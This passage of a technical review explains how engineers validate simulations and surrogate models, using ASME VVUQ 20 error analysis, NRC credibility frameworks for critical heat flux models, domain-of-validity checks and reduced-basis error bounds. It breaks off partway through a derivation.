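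Meshes may need to be very fine to meet this condition. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 review which found that simulations of steady flow often need a mesh error as small as 0.1% before the expected order appears. Phillips and Roy (2014) describe Richardson extrapolation as accurate only on sufficiently fine meshes. Roy warns that when the mesh is far too coarse, no safety factor is sure to be large enough. Sudden changes in the solution can also make the observed order differ from the theory. In a simulation of air flowing over a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, the estimated error in surface heating on the finest mesh was about 0.5%, and the observed order matched the theory everywhere except where the flow turned turbulent.

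Repeating a mesh study for every run would take a lot of computing time, so Freitas suggests studying one representative case and using the mesh it justifies for the rest. In his example, fluid flows through a ring-shaped gap around a wire-wrapped hub, and the quantity of interest is the friction on the wire. He tried five meshes, ranging from 0.4 million to 10 million cells, and chose the middle one, which had a GCI of 2% and ran in 30% and 20% of the time needed for the two finer meshes. A team generating training data for a surrogate could do the same, as long as the representative case still resembled all the others. If the design changes substantially, the team needs a new mesh study.

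### Separating model error from the other errors

Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, traces VVUQ 20 to a US Navy research programme, run from 1996 to 2000, on whether flow codes were reliable enough to help design the next generation of naval vessels. Researchers compared simulations with experiments on model ships in three towing tanks. Coleman later chaired the committee that wrote the standard.

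The method starts with the difference between the simulated value $S$ and the measured value $D$:

$$E = S - D$$

Each of these differs from the true value $T$. The simulation contains model error, numerical error, and error from inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as a material property. The measurement contains an error of its own, so

$$S = T + \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}}, \qquad D = T + \delta_D.$$

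Subtracting removes the unknown true value:

$$E = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D$$

Engineers know $E$ once they have made the comparison, but not the individual errors. For each error except model error, they estimate a standard uncertainty $u$, which describes its likely size in the same way that a standard deviation does. They combine the three into a validation uncertainty:

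$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

Squaring before adding reflects the fact that independent errors partly cancel more often than they all push the same way. The model error then lies in the interval

$$E - k\,u_{\text{val}} \;\le\; \delta_{\text{model}} \;\le\; E + k\,u_{\text{val}},$$

with a confidence that depends on the coverage factor $k$. If the combined errors follow a bell curve, $k = 1$ corresponds to about 68% confidence and $k = 2$ to about 95%.

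As an invented example, take a heat exchanger for which the simulation predicts a heat flow of 105 watts and a test measures 100. The fine-mesh GCI is 4 watts. Because the GCI covers about 95% of cases, Freitas treats it as two standard uncertainties, so $u_{\text{num}}$ is 2 watts. The main uncertain input is the coolant flow. Each extra 1% of flow adds 1.5 watts to the prediction, and the standard uncertainty in the flow is 2%, so $u_{\text{input}}$ is 3 watts. The instruments have a standard uncertainty of 2 watts. Therefore

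$$E = 105 - 100 = 5, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 3^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.1.$$

At $k = 1$, the model error lies between 0.9 and 9.1 watts, so the model probably predicts too much heat flow. At $k = 2$, the interval runs from −3.2 to 13.2 watts, so the engineers can no longer rule out a model error of zero.

With more uncertain inputs, they could calculate the effect of each one separately and combine the effects in the same way, or they could run the simulation many times with randomly chosen inputs and see how much the answer varies. The second method may take thousands of runs, so they may prefer a surrogate. If a surrogate supplies the 105 watts, its error relative to the simulation is another part of $E$. A surrogate uncertainty of 2 watts would raise $u_{\text{val}}$ to 4.6 watts. Leaving out a term makes the interval too narrow, as in the airfoil study, where Kirsch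 and colleagues had no estimate of the input uncertainty.

Engineers may instead treat input error as part of the model error. In the example, $u_{\text{val}}$ would fall to 2.8 watts and the interval at $k = 1$ would narrow to between 2.2 and 7.8 watts. But this interval applies only to the model with those input values, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison if they corrected the coolant flow value.

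ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) applies the method to two models of a finned-tube heat exchanger, one of which accounts for imperfect heat transfer where the fins meet the tube. Engineers can calculate an interval for each model to see whether the extra physics reduces the model error or the data are too uncertain to show a difference.

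### Several measurements at once

Most experiments produce many measurements, and the basic method treats each one separately. ASME's supplement *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (VVUQ 20.1, 2024) combines them into an overall assessment. The measurements may be of one variable at different places or times, of different variables at the same place and time, or a mixture.

The metric can also account for errors that several measurements share. A badly calibrated sensor, for instance, may read too low at every condition. A standard statistic for combining such results is

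$$d^2 = \mathbf{E}^{\mathsf T}\, \mathbf{V}^{-1}\, \mathbf{E},$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ lists the differences between simulation and data, and the matrix $\mathbf{V}$ contains their uncertainties and the correlations between them. If the model is perfect and the uncertainties are right, $d^2$ will on average equal the number of measurements.

Suppose engineers test the heat exchanger at two conditions. The validation uncertainty is 4.1 watts at each, and most of it comes from sources shared by both tests, so the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the simulation is 5 watts too high both times, $d^2$ is 1.6, which is unremarkable for two measurements because a single shared error could explain both differences. If it is 5 watts too high at one condition and 5 watts too low at the other, $d^2$ is 14.7. With bell-curve errors, a perfect model would produce a value at least that large in fewer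 than one in a thousand comparisons. An engineer who looked at each difference separately could not distinguish the two cases, because every difference is 5 watts in size.

A combined score, like an average error, can hide a large error at a single point. *Workshop on the Assessment of a Multivariate Metric for Validation*, by Eça, Lopes and colleagues, presents a test case well suited to studying this problem, set for a 2020 ASME symposium. Air flows over a flat plate, first smoothly, then through a transition to turbulence. Participants calculated the combined score for groups of points covering all three regions, using two models of the transition, so that the organisers could compare the results with those from the point-by-point method. The plate's angle to the flow was uncertain by 0.2 degrees, and an error in this angle affects the predictions at many points together.

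### Comparing distributions

Some quantities vary from one test to the next even with perfect instruments. Beams that look identical bend by different amounts because the stiffness of their material varies. A model of such beams should predict a distribution of deflections, and engineers need to compare that distribution with the one they measure.

The area metric does this using cumulative distributions. For each value $x$, let $F_S(x)$ be the fraction of predicted results at or below $x$, and $F_D(x)$ the fraction of measured results. The metric is the area between the two curves:

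$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_S(x) - F_D(x)|\,dx$$

The area has the same units as the predicted quantity. If five beams deflect by 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 millimetres, and the model predicts 101, 103, 105, 107 and 109, the area is 5 millimetres. A model that predicted exactly 100 millimetres for every beam would have the right average, but its area would still be 2.4 millimetres because it leaves out the variation between beams.

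Slides from Sandia National Laboratories associate the area metric with ASME's solid-mechanics standard and with systems that vary at random. They associate the subtraction in VVUQ 20 mainly with quantities that have a single true value. Engineers need to know whether their distributions describe real variation or uncertainty about a single value. If the predicted and measured distributions both describe variation between beams, an exact match means the model has reproduced that variation. If both describe uncertainty about one beam's deflection, an exact match shows only that the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, and the model may still be wrong.

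*Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) applies both procedures to the same problem, the tip deflection of a hollow, tapered beam made of a material with variable stiffness. Both procedures are meant to estimate the model error, so choosing between the standards partly means choosing how to represent the uncertainty.

The area metric compares only one output at a time. White, Mahadevan and colleagues (2022) set out to extend it to several outputs in *Multi-Metric Validation Under Uncertainty for Multivariate Model Outputs and Limited Measurements*. Engineers may also know the range of an input but not which values within it are more likely. Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) therefore predicted a p-box, a pair of curves enclosing the possible cumulative distributions, for a validation problem set by Sandia. The curves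 are further apart when engineers know less about the inputs, and measurements that fall within a wide gap are little evidence that the model is accurate.

ASME has been preparing a separate standard on such metrics, VVUQ 10.30. An undated symposium abstract, *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, describes the standard as almost complete and expresses the hope of ending the practice of reporting only that "the data looks similar". ASME's March 2026 portfolio does not list the standard.

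### How a comparison can mislead

Poor measurements can make a poor model look acceptable. If the engineers repeat the heat exchanger test with cheaper instruments, whose standard uncertainty is 10 watts instead of 2, the validation uncertainty rises from 4.1 to 10.6 watts. The interval for the model error widens to between −5.6 and 15.6 watts, so the engineers know less about the model than before. But the 5-watt difference is now well within the uncertainty, so someone might report that the model agrees with the data. A coarse mesh has a similar effect because it increases the numerical uncertainty.

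Coleman's interpretation is more careful. When $E$ is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model error is probably close to $E$. When $E$ is smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, but those may be large. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates model error and is not a pass/fail test. A team that needs a decision can compare the far end of the interval with the largest model error its design can tolerate. If that limit is 10 watts, the original test supports the model at $k = 1$, where the interval ends at 9.1 watts, but not at $k = 2$, where it ends at 13.2 watts. The test with cheaper instruments doesn't support the model at either value of $k$.

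Reusing calibration data is a more serious problem because it can make $E$ zero without making the model right. Suppose the exchanger really transfers 97 watts but the instruments read 100. An engineer adjusts the thermal contact between the fins and the tube until the simulation also gives 100. $E$ is now zero, but the simulation is 3 watts too high. The formula for $u_{\text{val}}$ no longer applies, because it assumes that simulation and measurement errors are independent, and the adjustment has copied the measurement error into the simulation.

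Calibration can also compensate for missing physics. Suppose a model assumes that heat flow is proportional to coolant flow, while the real exchanger transfers 100 watts at one litre per minute and 160 watts at two. After calibration at one litre per minute, the model matches the exchanger exactly at that flow, but at two litres per minute it predicts 200 watts, 40 more than the exchanger transfers. A new measurement at the higher flow would reveal this error, but the calibration data would not. The same problem arises less obviously when engineers revise a model after a disappointing result and repeat the comparison with the same data. EASA's draft memorandum therefore advises withholding validation measurements from the analysts.

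Even a comparison with fresh, precise data applies only to the condition tested. VVUQ 20 covers a specified variable at a specified point, when the engineers have simulated the actual experiment. Freitas therefore distinguishes the general equations from a particular simulation with all its inputs and boundary conditions. One comparison validates only that simulation, and supporting the general equations requires a collection of comparisons. Good agreement at one and three litres per minute would not by itself establish the error at two, since the coolant might turn turbulent in between. To use the model at two litres per minute, the engineers would need evidence about how its error changes between the tested flows.

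## Setting and enforcing the limits of a validated domain

Before engineers can use a model under untested conditions, someone has to decide which of those conditions the evidence supports, set limits accordingly, and keep users within them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience of this with models that predict when boiling water will stop cooling nuclear fuel effectively. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) describes how NRC staff judge these models, drawing on about 40 years of reviews. It is a textbook for reviewers, not a regulation. The NRC issued it as a draft for comment in March 2019 and still listed it as a draft in August 2025.

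### Three domains

Each input to a model, such as pressure or flow rate, is one dimension of a space, and each combination of input values is a point in that space. Engineers need to distinguish three regions of it:

- The validation domain is the range of conditions covered by comparisons between the model and measurements.
- The application domain is the range of conditions over which users are permitted to run the model.
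- The expected domain is the part of the application domain in which they are likely to run it.

Suppose engineers have tested a model at pressures from 8 to 14 megapascals (MPa), their company permits its use from 6 to 16 MPa, and the plant runs between 10 and 15 MPa. Permitting untested use from 6 to 8 MPa does little harm, because the plant never runs at those pressures. But between 14 and 15 MPa, the plant relies on the model where it hasn't been tested.

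The comparisons cover only a finite set of points, so the validation domain always depends on a judgement about how far beyond each point the result still holds.

The term "application domain" has more than one meaning. *Identification of Nonconservative Subregions in Empirical Models* (Kaizer, 2015) uses it for the whole space over which a model is applied, as defined by the ranges of its inputs. *Physics-guided Coverage Mapping (PCM)* (Abdel-Khalik, Hawari and Wang, 2015) uses it for the reactor conditions that engineers want to predict. Experiments should fill the application domain in the first sense, but they may lie entirely outside it in the second.

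A surrogate's validation domain depends on the range of the measurements, not on how widely engineers have run the simulation. If they train a surrogate on simulated pressures from 5 to 20 MPa but have measurements only from 8 to 14 MPa, the surrogate may match the simulation throughout the simulated range, but nobody knows how well either one matches the plant at 18 MPa.

### Models of boiling in a reactor

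In a reactor, water flows past hot fuel rods. Bubbles form on a rod's surface and break away, carrying off heat efficiently. If the rod gives off too much heat for the conditions, vapour may blanket the surface, or the thin film of water on it may dry out. The rod then passes heat to the water much less easily, so its surface gets hotter, and the metal cladding may weaken or melt. Kaizer and colleagues call this change a critical boiling transition. The critical heat flux is the heat flow per unit of surface area at which it happens.

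The models take conditions such as pressure and flow rate and predict the heat flux or power at which the transition would occur. Engineers compare this prediction with the actual power to find the margin. A prediction that is too high is dangerous because it makes the margin look larger than it is.

Researchers have no agreed theory of the mechanism behind critical heat flux in pressurised-water reactors, according to a report from the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of LWRs, a US research programme on light-water reactors. Formulas fitted to experiments match particular datasets fairly well but often fail outside the range of those data. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) describes machine learning as an active alternative, but a trained network is also fitted to data, so it may fail outside their range too.

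NRC staff give these models no credit for any physics in their formulas. Kaizer and colleagues say that a model would be acceptable even if its developer had guessed the coefficients, as long as someone had quantified its error. The same largely applies to the data-fit surrogates described earlier. In a 2019 presentation to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Kaizer said that the framework would suit any data-driven model once reviewers had adjusted the details.

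The staff want to know the model's error as engineers will use it, which may differ from its error in a simple comparison. In a test for a pressurised-water reactor, several rods may go through the transition at once, and instruments record which ones. A safety analysis instead uses a single value, the smallest margin in any channel between rods, so developers have to calculate the error from that value.

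Kaizer and colleagues treat the errors at tested points, which they call validation errors, as a sample from the population of all errors the model would make across the expected domain. If the sample is representative, its statistics describe the whole population. Engineers can then set one safety limit for the whole domain. For pressurised-water reactors, they usually design this limit to protect the hottest rod with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

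This step turns errors measured at individual points into permission to use a model over a region. It also requires data the developer did not use to fit the model, and staff have most often accepted models for which the developer held back 20% or 30% of the measurements. The sample can still be unrepresentative if the tests miss part of the domain, or if the overall statistics hide a part where the model is much worse than elsewhere.

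### The box and the jelly bean

Developers normally define the application domain by giving each input a minimum and a maximum:

$$P_{\min} \le P \le P_{\max}, \qquad G_{\min} \le G \le G_{\max}, \qquad \dots$$

Here $P$ is pressure and $G$ is mass flux, the mass of water passing through each square metre per second. With two inputs these limits form a rectangle, with three a box, and with more a "hyper-rectangle". The advantage is that a computer can check them instantly. The disadvantage is that the box usually contains large areas without tests. Kaizer and colleagues distinguish six types of region:

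| Region | Position | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Inside the box, among the tests | Supported by data |
| Localised hole | Inside the box, with few or no tests but with tests all around | Generally acceptable if the hole is small |
| Edge | Inside the box, with few or no tests and with tests on only some sides | Reasonable near the data, but needs other justification further away |
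| Isolated known unknown | Inside the box and far from any test, but with other grounds for trusting the model | Acceptable if justified |
| Isolated region | Inside the box, far from any test, with unknown model behaviour | Should be ruled out |
| Outside region | Outside the box | Flagged by the computer code |

An isolated known unknown may arise at very low flow. Developers often build models in which the critical heat flux falls to zero when the flow does. But still water can remove a good deal of heat by boiling, so the prediction is far too low, which is a safe error.

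In an isolated region, the model might happen to be accurate, or it might return a physically impossible value, such as a negative heat flux. The model's developers tend to know where these regions are and avoid them, but a new user may not. The range check will not flag these regions because they lie inside the box.

Such regions exist because the inputs in a real plant tend to vary together. Suppose the tests cover low pressures only at low flow and high pressures only at high flow. A condition with low pressure and high flow passes both range checks, although no test comes near it. The expected domain follows the combinations that occur in normal operation and foreseeable disturbances, so it has a complicated, often curved shape, which one engineer called a "hyper-jelly bean". Developers do not usually write an exact formula for it, so Kaizer and colleagues keep it separate from the application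 domain.

### Judging whether the tests cover the expected domain

Kaizer and colleagues rank the evidence for each requirement in levels. The levels are only an ordering, so level 2 is not twice as good as level 1. They also report which level NRC staff have accepted most often. A developer with evidence below that level may need a stronger justification, especially if the plant will run close to the limit.

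For data coverage there are four levels:

1. Reviewers look at each input separately.
2. They plot every pair of inputs and compare the location of the tests with the conditions expected in the plant.
3. They consider every set of three inputs.
4. They consider all the inputs together.

Staff most often accept level 2, which plots the inputs in pairs. A model with six inputs needs 15 of these plots, and plotting the inputs in threes would take 20. Level 1 is no longer considered sufficient because it ignores combinations of inputs, such as low pressure with high flow.

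Checking coverage two inputs at a time can also hide gaps. Suppose each of three inputs can be low (0) or high (1), and engineers test the combinations 000, 110, 101 and 011. They have tested only four of the eight possible combinations, and have missed the one where all three inputs are high. Yet a plot of any two inputs shows tests in all four corners, so coverage looks complete.

Kaizer and colleagues know of no method for level 4. There is also no fixed minimum density of tests, partly because there is no obvious way to combine a distance in pressure with a distance in flow. Reviewers generally compare the density with the test density for models the NRC has already approved. Developers tend to run most tests near normal operation, but the fuel may come closest to a boiling transition under other conditions.

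If the expected domain contains sparse regions, staff usually want a reason to accept the model there. The developer may show that the model's predictions in the region are conservative, that the fuel cannot operate there, or that the region is not really sparse. Otherwise, engineers can add a penalty to the predictions in that region alone. The developer should also identify sparse regions outside the expected domain, but does not need to justify the model there.

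### Keeping users inside the limits

The computer code that runs the model can enforce the box with varying strictness. Kaizer and colleagues again give four levels:

1. The code makes no check, and an analyst looks for violations in the output.
2. The code prints a warning and continues.
3. The code reports an error and continues.
4. The code reports an error and stops.

Staff most often accept levels 3 and 4. Manual checking is impractical for more than a few simulations, and users may not realise how serious a warning is. The choice also depends on whether the code or the company's quality assurance programme enforces the limits. Stopping is the safest response for the prediction itself, but an error message may be enough if the company's procedures prevent anyone from using the flagged result.

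Some conditions on a model's use are not among its inputs. A boiling model for a pressurised-water reactor receives local pressures and flows from a larger code, which calculates them with its own models. If a user selects different options in that code, the boiling model may receive different inputs even though nothing in the plant has changed. Staff therefore usually expect developers to validate and apply the model with the same code and options. Changing the code does not necessarily require new experiments, because the developer can rerun the old comparisons and recalculate the errors.

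As another example, developers generally fit boiling models to tests under constant conditions, but safety analysts apply them to events in which power and flow change quickly. For pressurised-water reactors, experience suggests that the predictions remain accurate or err on the safe side. Staff expect more experimental evidence for boiling-water reactors, where suitable tests are easier to run.

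A range check cannot protect against a condition that nobody thought to list. Dennis Bley, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, raised a similar concern about the whole framework, saying that reviewers may discover a missing requirement only after something has gone badly wrong. Reed Anzalone, who helped write the framework, replied that decades of reviews had probably made the list of requirements about as complete as possible, but he agreed that the problem would be harder in areas where the agency had less experience.

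### Unsafe subregions

A model may perform worse in one part of its expected domain even when tests cover the whole domain. This is dangerous in a nonconservative subregion, where the model overestimates the critical heat flux by more than the safety limit allows.

Developers first check whether they can treat different groups of tests as one population, such as tests in which the rods had different distributions of heat along their length. If the groups differ, developers base the limit on the group with the worst errors. But running many statistical tests makes false alarms more likely. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 14 independent statistical tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm when all the groups are the same.

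An unsafe subregion may not match any of these groups. Reviewers used to look for one by plotting the errors against one input at a time. Kaizer tested this practice by placing an unsafe subregion in a critical heat flux model. The usual methods missed it, but a method that examined several inputs together found it.

A plot against one input can miss such a region. Suppose a model has three inputs, one of them pressure, and overpredicts by 10% only when all three are in the top fifth of their ranges. If 500 tests are spread evenly over the box, only about 4 fall in this region. On a plot against pressure, those 4 are mixed with 96 others in the top fifth and raise the average error there by 0.4 percentage points. A three-dimensional plot of all the inputs shows them together in one corner.

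The 2015 method handles up to three inputs. A reviewer picks out suspicious regions by eye, then uses a statistical test to check whether the errors there are worse than chance would explain. According to Kaizer and colleagues, recent reviews that used this kind of method found several unsafe subregions that needed more analysis or testing. The older plots had therefore missed real problems as well as the one Kaizer planted.

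According to Kaizer and colleagues, a reviewer can conclude at most that no obvious unsafe subregion has turned up, because proving that none exists would take a very large number of tests. With six inputs, a region that spans 32% of each input's range fills only about 0.1% of the box formed by those ranges. If engineers placed 1,000 tests at random in the box, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none landed in that region.

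Pivovar and Wieckhorst (2019), in *Quantile Regressions Applied to Pressurized Water Reactor CHF Correlation Safety Criteria*, argue that unsafe subregions become more likely as models grow more complex and cover wider ranges. They consider applying the worst subregion's limit everywhere too restrictive, and propose a limit that varies smoothly with the conditions. This makes better use of an accurate model but still requires enough data in each region to set the limit.

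### Why boxes fail in many dimensions

The corners of a box cause more trouble as the number of inputs grows. Imagine that the tests fill a round ball that just touches every side of the box. For an even number of inputs $n$, the ball takes up this share of the box:

$$\frac{V_{\text{ball}}}{V_{\text{box}}} = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,(n/2)!}$$

| Inputs | Corners of the box | Share of the box inside the ball |
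|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 79% |
| 4 | 16 | 31% |
| 6 | 64 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.25% |

With two inputs, the tests cover most of the area that the range limits permit. With six, which is typical for a boiling model, the limits permit about 12 times as much space as the tests cover, and with ten, about 400 times as much. The corners also get further from the centre as inputs are added, and with ten inputs a corner is more than three times as far from it as the middle of a side is.

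Real tests do not form a perfect ball, and the untested space matters only if someone uses the model there. A plant that stays inside its jelly-bean-shaped region may never operate near a corner of the allowed ranges. But as the number of inputs grows, passing the range check becomes weaker evidence that a condition resembles anything tested. The evidence would be weaker still for neural networks, whose internal activations can have thousands of dimensions.

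### Convex hulls and distances

A convex hull follows the data more closely than a box. It is the smallest region that contains all the test points and every straight line between them. A condition $x$ lies inside it if it is a weighted average of the tests $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1$$

A computer can check whether a point lies inside the hull without constructing the hull. If all the tests lie in a diagonal band from low pressure and low flow to high pressure and high flow, the hull excludes the two empty corners that a box would include.

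The main weakness of a convex hull is that it ignores gaps between the tests. If the tests form two separate clusters, the hull includes all the empty space between them. If they form a curved shape, the hull fills in the hollow side. A single unusual test can also stretch the hull a long way towards a region with no other data.

With many inputs, a hull may also be too small to be useful. Suppose engineers start from a central condition and test each input at its minimum and maximum while holding the others fixed. The hull of these tests fills half of the box formed by the input ranges when there are two inputs, but only 1/720 of it when there are six. Most combinations of moderately high inputs then fall outside the hull, although some may be close to a test.

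Distance measures deal with gaps directly. A simple one finds the nearest test after dividing the difference in each input by a chosen scale $s_j$:

$$d(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

The code can then reject any condition for which $d(x)$ exceeds a limit. Choosing the scales is difficult. If engineers divide by the width of each range, a tenth of the pressure range counts the same as a tenth of the flow range, although the model's error may be far more sensitive to flow.

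Another option, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for inputs that vary together. It measures how far a condition is from the average test, relative to the spread of the tests in that direction. Suppose pressure and flow have a correlation of 0.9 in the tests. A condition with both inputs 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If the flow is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, the distance is 6.7. A box might accept both conditions. The Mahalanobis distance treats the tests as one oval cloud, however, so it can also miss a hole in the middle. Developers of machine-learned surrogates use similar measures to detect unfamiliar inputs.

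Kaizer and colleagues rank a domain defined by a maximum distance from the tests above one defined by a box. They also write that methods for restricting the domain to regions with data do not yet exist. This is too strong as a statement about mathematics, since hulls and distances are well established, but there is no agreed way to choose the scales and the maximum distance for a safety decision.

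That choice depends on how quickly the model's error can change. If the error $e$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a test at $x_i$ limits the error at any other condition:

$$|e(x)| \le |e(x_i)| + L\,\lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

For example, if the error is 3% at 10 MPa and can change by at most $L = 2$ percentage points per MPa, it is no more than 6% at 11.5 MPa. This bound is guaranteed only if $L$ is large enough. Tests can show that an assumed $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the error might jump between tested points. Engineers need a physical reason to rule that out.

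### Estimating the error beyond the tests

Sometimes nobody can test the conditions that matter. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues point out that no experiment short of running the reactor itself reproduces its conditions exactly, and that a new design has to rely on existing experiments until it operates. Improvements to existing designs also go beyond the range of old data. In a public response to the framework, *Comments on NRC ML19073A249*, Yang (2019) notes that newer fuels can withstand more heat before the transition, so tests have to reach higher powers, and asks whether a test facility that has proved accurate over one range can be trusted beyond it.

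Oberkampf and Roy, in their 2010 textbook on verification and validation, propose extrapolating the model's error. Engineers calculate the area metric at each tested condition, fit a simple curve to the results, and use it to estimate the metric at an untested condition. They also calculate a prediction interval, which allows for scatter in the data and widens with distance from the tested conditions. They then extend the model's predicted range on both sides by the upper end of that interval.

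Suppose the metric for a heat exchanger is 2.0, 2.6, 2.9, 3.7 and 3.8 watts at coolant flows of 1 to 5 litres per minute. A straight line fitted to these values gives 5.4 watts at 8 litres per minute, and the upper limit of the 95% prediction interval is 6.4 watts. If the model predicts between 150 and 160 watts at that flow, the engineers would widen the range by 6.4 watts at each end and report about 144 to 166 watts.

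Extrapolating the error with a straight-line fit is more realistic than assuming that the error stays the same, but the resulting interval is reliable only if the error keeps following that line. If the flow changes character at 6 litres per minute, the earlier measurements can't be used to estimate the error beyond that point. The method also needs more data as inputs are added. With six inputs, a linear fit has 7 coefficients to estimate, and one that allows for curvature and interactions has 28.

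In physics-based scaling, the subject of VVUQ 30.1, engineers start from the forces and processes at work in a system. They combine the variables into dimensionless numbers, such as the Reynolds number, and design a small experiment in which the important numbers match those of the full-size system. If all of these numbers match, the two systems should behave alike.

A scale model can rarely match all the dimensionless numbers of the full-size system. A ship model, for example, should have the same Froude number as the ship, so that it makes waves of the right shape, and the same Reynolds number, so that friction acts in the right proportion. At 1/25 scale, matching the Froude number requires the model to move at a fifth of the ship's speed, while matching the Reynolds number in the same water requires 25 times the ship's speed. Engineers match the Froude number and correct for friction by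 calculation, so the result depends partly on the correction. Scaling can also fail if engineers leave out a process that is negligible in the small experiment but important at full size.

One way to avoid the problem is to test at full size, though this isn't possible for a whole reactor in an accident. At the 2019 meeting of the NRC's advisory committee, a representative of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries described an emergency water tank about nine metres tall. Engineers used models as small as 1/8.4 scale to confirm how it worked, then tested it at full size and used those measurements to derive the equations for their accident analysis.

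Another approach traces errors to causes that the experiment and the reactor share. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues write the two predictions as

$$y_{\text{ex}} = f_{\text{ex}}(x, u), \qquad y_{\text{rc}} = f_{\text{rc}}(x, v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ describe the two designs and $x$ contains physical data common to both, such as how readily neutrons react with uranium. Conventionally, engineers adjust $x$ until the first prediction fits the measurements, with a penalty for moving it far from its accepted value, and then use the adjusted $x$ for the reactor.

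Suppose the model predicts 100 units in the experiment and the measurement is 97. If raising $x$ by 1% raises the model's prediction by 2 units for the experiment and 4 for the reactor, reducing $x$ by 1.5% removes the 3-unit difference in the experiment and lowers the reactor prediction by 6 units. This adjustment improves the reactor prediction if $x$ was wrong, but makes it worse if the difference came from a faulty instrument or from physics that matters only in the experiment.

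Abdel-Khalik and colleagues report that many physicists dislike adjusting basic data in this way. They propose using simulations of both the experiment and the reactor to carry the measured error over to the reactor. They also propose measuring "coverage", the share of the uncertainty in the reactor prediction that the experiments can account for. Low coverage means that an experiment provides little information about the reactor, however accurate it is. But because coverage is calculated from the simulations, physics missing from both will not lower it.

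Engineers may also use a more physical model to support a fitted formula. In *Quantification of Uncertainties Associated With Using 28-Element BLA CHF Correlation*, Hasanein, Parlatan and colleagues address concerns about applying a boiling formula outside its tested range by citing the ability of a separate code, ASSERT, to represent the underlying phenomena. This support is only as strong as the independent evidence for ASSERT under those conditions. Without such evidence, the two models could agree because both are wrong in the same way.

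New data may eventually show that an extrapolation was wrong. One member of the NRC's advisory committee asked how the framework would handle a formula fitted to 188 data points that no longer worked 20 years later, when there were 2,000. Anzalone answered that the framework requires reviewers to record exactly why they accepted a model, so that they can find any reason that new measurements contradict and reconsider the approval.

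## Residual-based error bounds for reduced-order models

For most surrogate models, engineers have to assume how fast the error can change between tested conditions. Reduced-order models are the main exception. They keep the governing equations, so engineers can calculate a bound on the error at the condition of interest without running the full model there.

The best-developed technique of this kind is the reduced basis method. Researchers who use it call a model "certified" if it comes with such a computable error bound, but the term does not imply approval by an aviation or medical regulator.

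### Building the reduced model

After discretisation, a linear full-order model is a large set of equations

$$A(\mu)\,u(\mu) = f,$$

where $u$ lists the unknowns, such as the temperature at every mesh point, and $\mu$ stands for the parameters that engineers want to vary, such as a conductivity or a thickness. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers solve the full model at one or more parameter values to get the snapshots.
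2. They use the snapshots as basis functions and look for approximate solutions $\hat u$ that are weighted sums of them.
3. They project the equations onto the basis. This means choosing the weights so that whatever is left over in the full equations is perpendicular to every basis function.
4. They calculate an error bound at many other parameter values, solve the full model where the bound is largest, add that solution to the basis, and repeat until the bound is small enough at every value on the list.

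An example with two equations is small enough to work by hand:

$$A(m) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1+m \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $m = 1$ the solution is (2/3, 1/3). Only its direction matters for the basis, so we can use (2, 1) and write every approximate solution as $\hat u = a\,(2, 1)$. Projecting the two equations onto this vector leaves a single equation:

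$$(5 + m)\,a = 2$$

At $m = 2$ this gives $a = 2/7$ and $\hat u$ = (0.571, 0.286). The exact solution is (0.6, 0.2).

The method is fast because the work splits into two stages. The matrix $A(m)$ is a fixed matrix plus $m$ times another fixed matrix, and projecting these two matrices produces the numbers 5 and 1 in the small equation. With a million unknowns, this projection takes a lot of computing, but engineers do it only once, in the offline stage. In the online stage, they insert a new $m$ and solve the small system, and the computing time doesn't depend on mesh size.

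This requires a matrix that splits into a few fixed parts, which is called affine parameter dependence. If the matrix doesn't split, engineers can approximate it with a sum of such parts. But Chen, Jiang and Narayan (2017) warn in *A robust error estimator and a residual-free error indicator* that the sum may need many terms, which makes the reduced model much slower.

### From the residual to a bound

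The residual is what the approximate solution leaves over in the full equations:

$$r = f - A\hat u$$

Engineers can calculate it without knowing the exact solution $u$. Because $f = Au$, the residual also equals $A(u - \hat u)$, so the unknown error $e = u - \hat u$ satisfies

$$A e = r.$$

A small residual therefore means a small error, unless the matrix can turn a large error into a small residual. The stability constant $\alpha$ measures how far it can do so. For a symmetric matrix like the one above, $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and if it is positive, every vector $e$ satisfies $\alpha\lVert e\rVert^2 \le e^{\mathsf T} A e$. Replacing $Ae$ with $r$ gives

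$$\alpha\,\lVert e\rVert^2 \;\le\; e^{\mathsf T} r \;\le\; \lVert e\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert,$$

where the second step uses the fact that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Dividing by $\alpha\lVert e\rVert$ gives the bound. Since $\alpha$ itself may be expensive to calculate, engineers can use any smaller positive number $\alpha_{\text{LB}}$ in its place:

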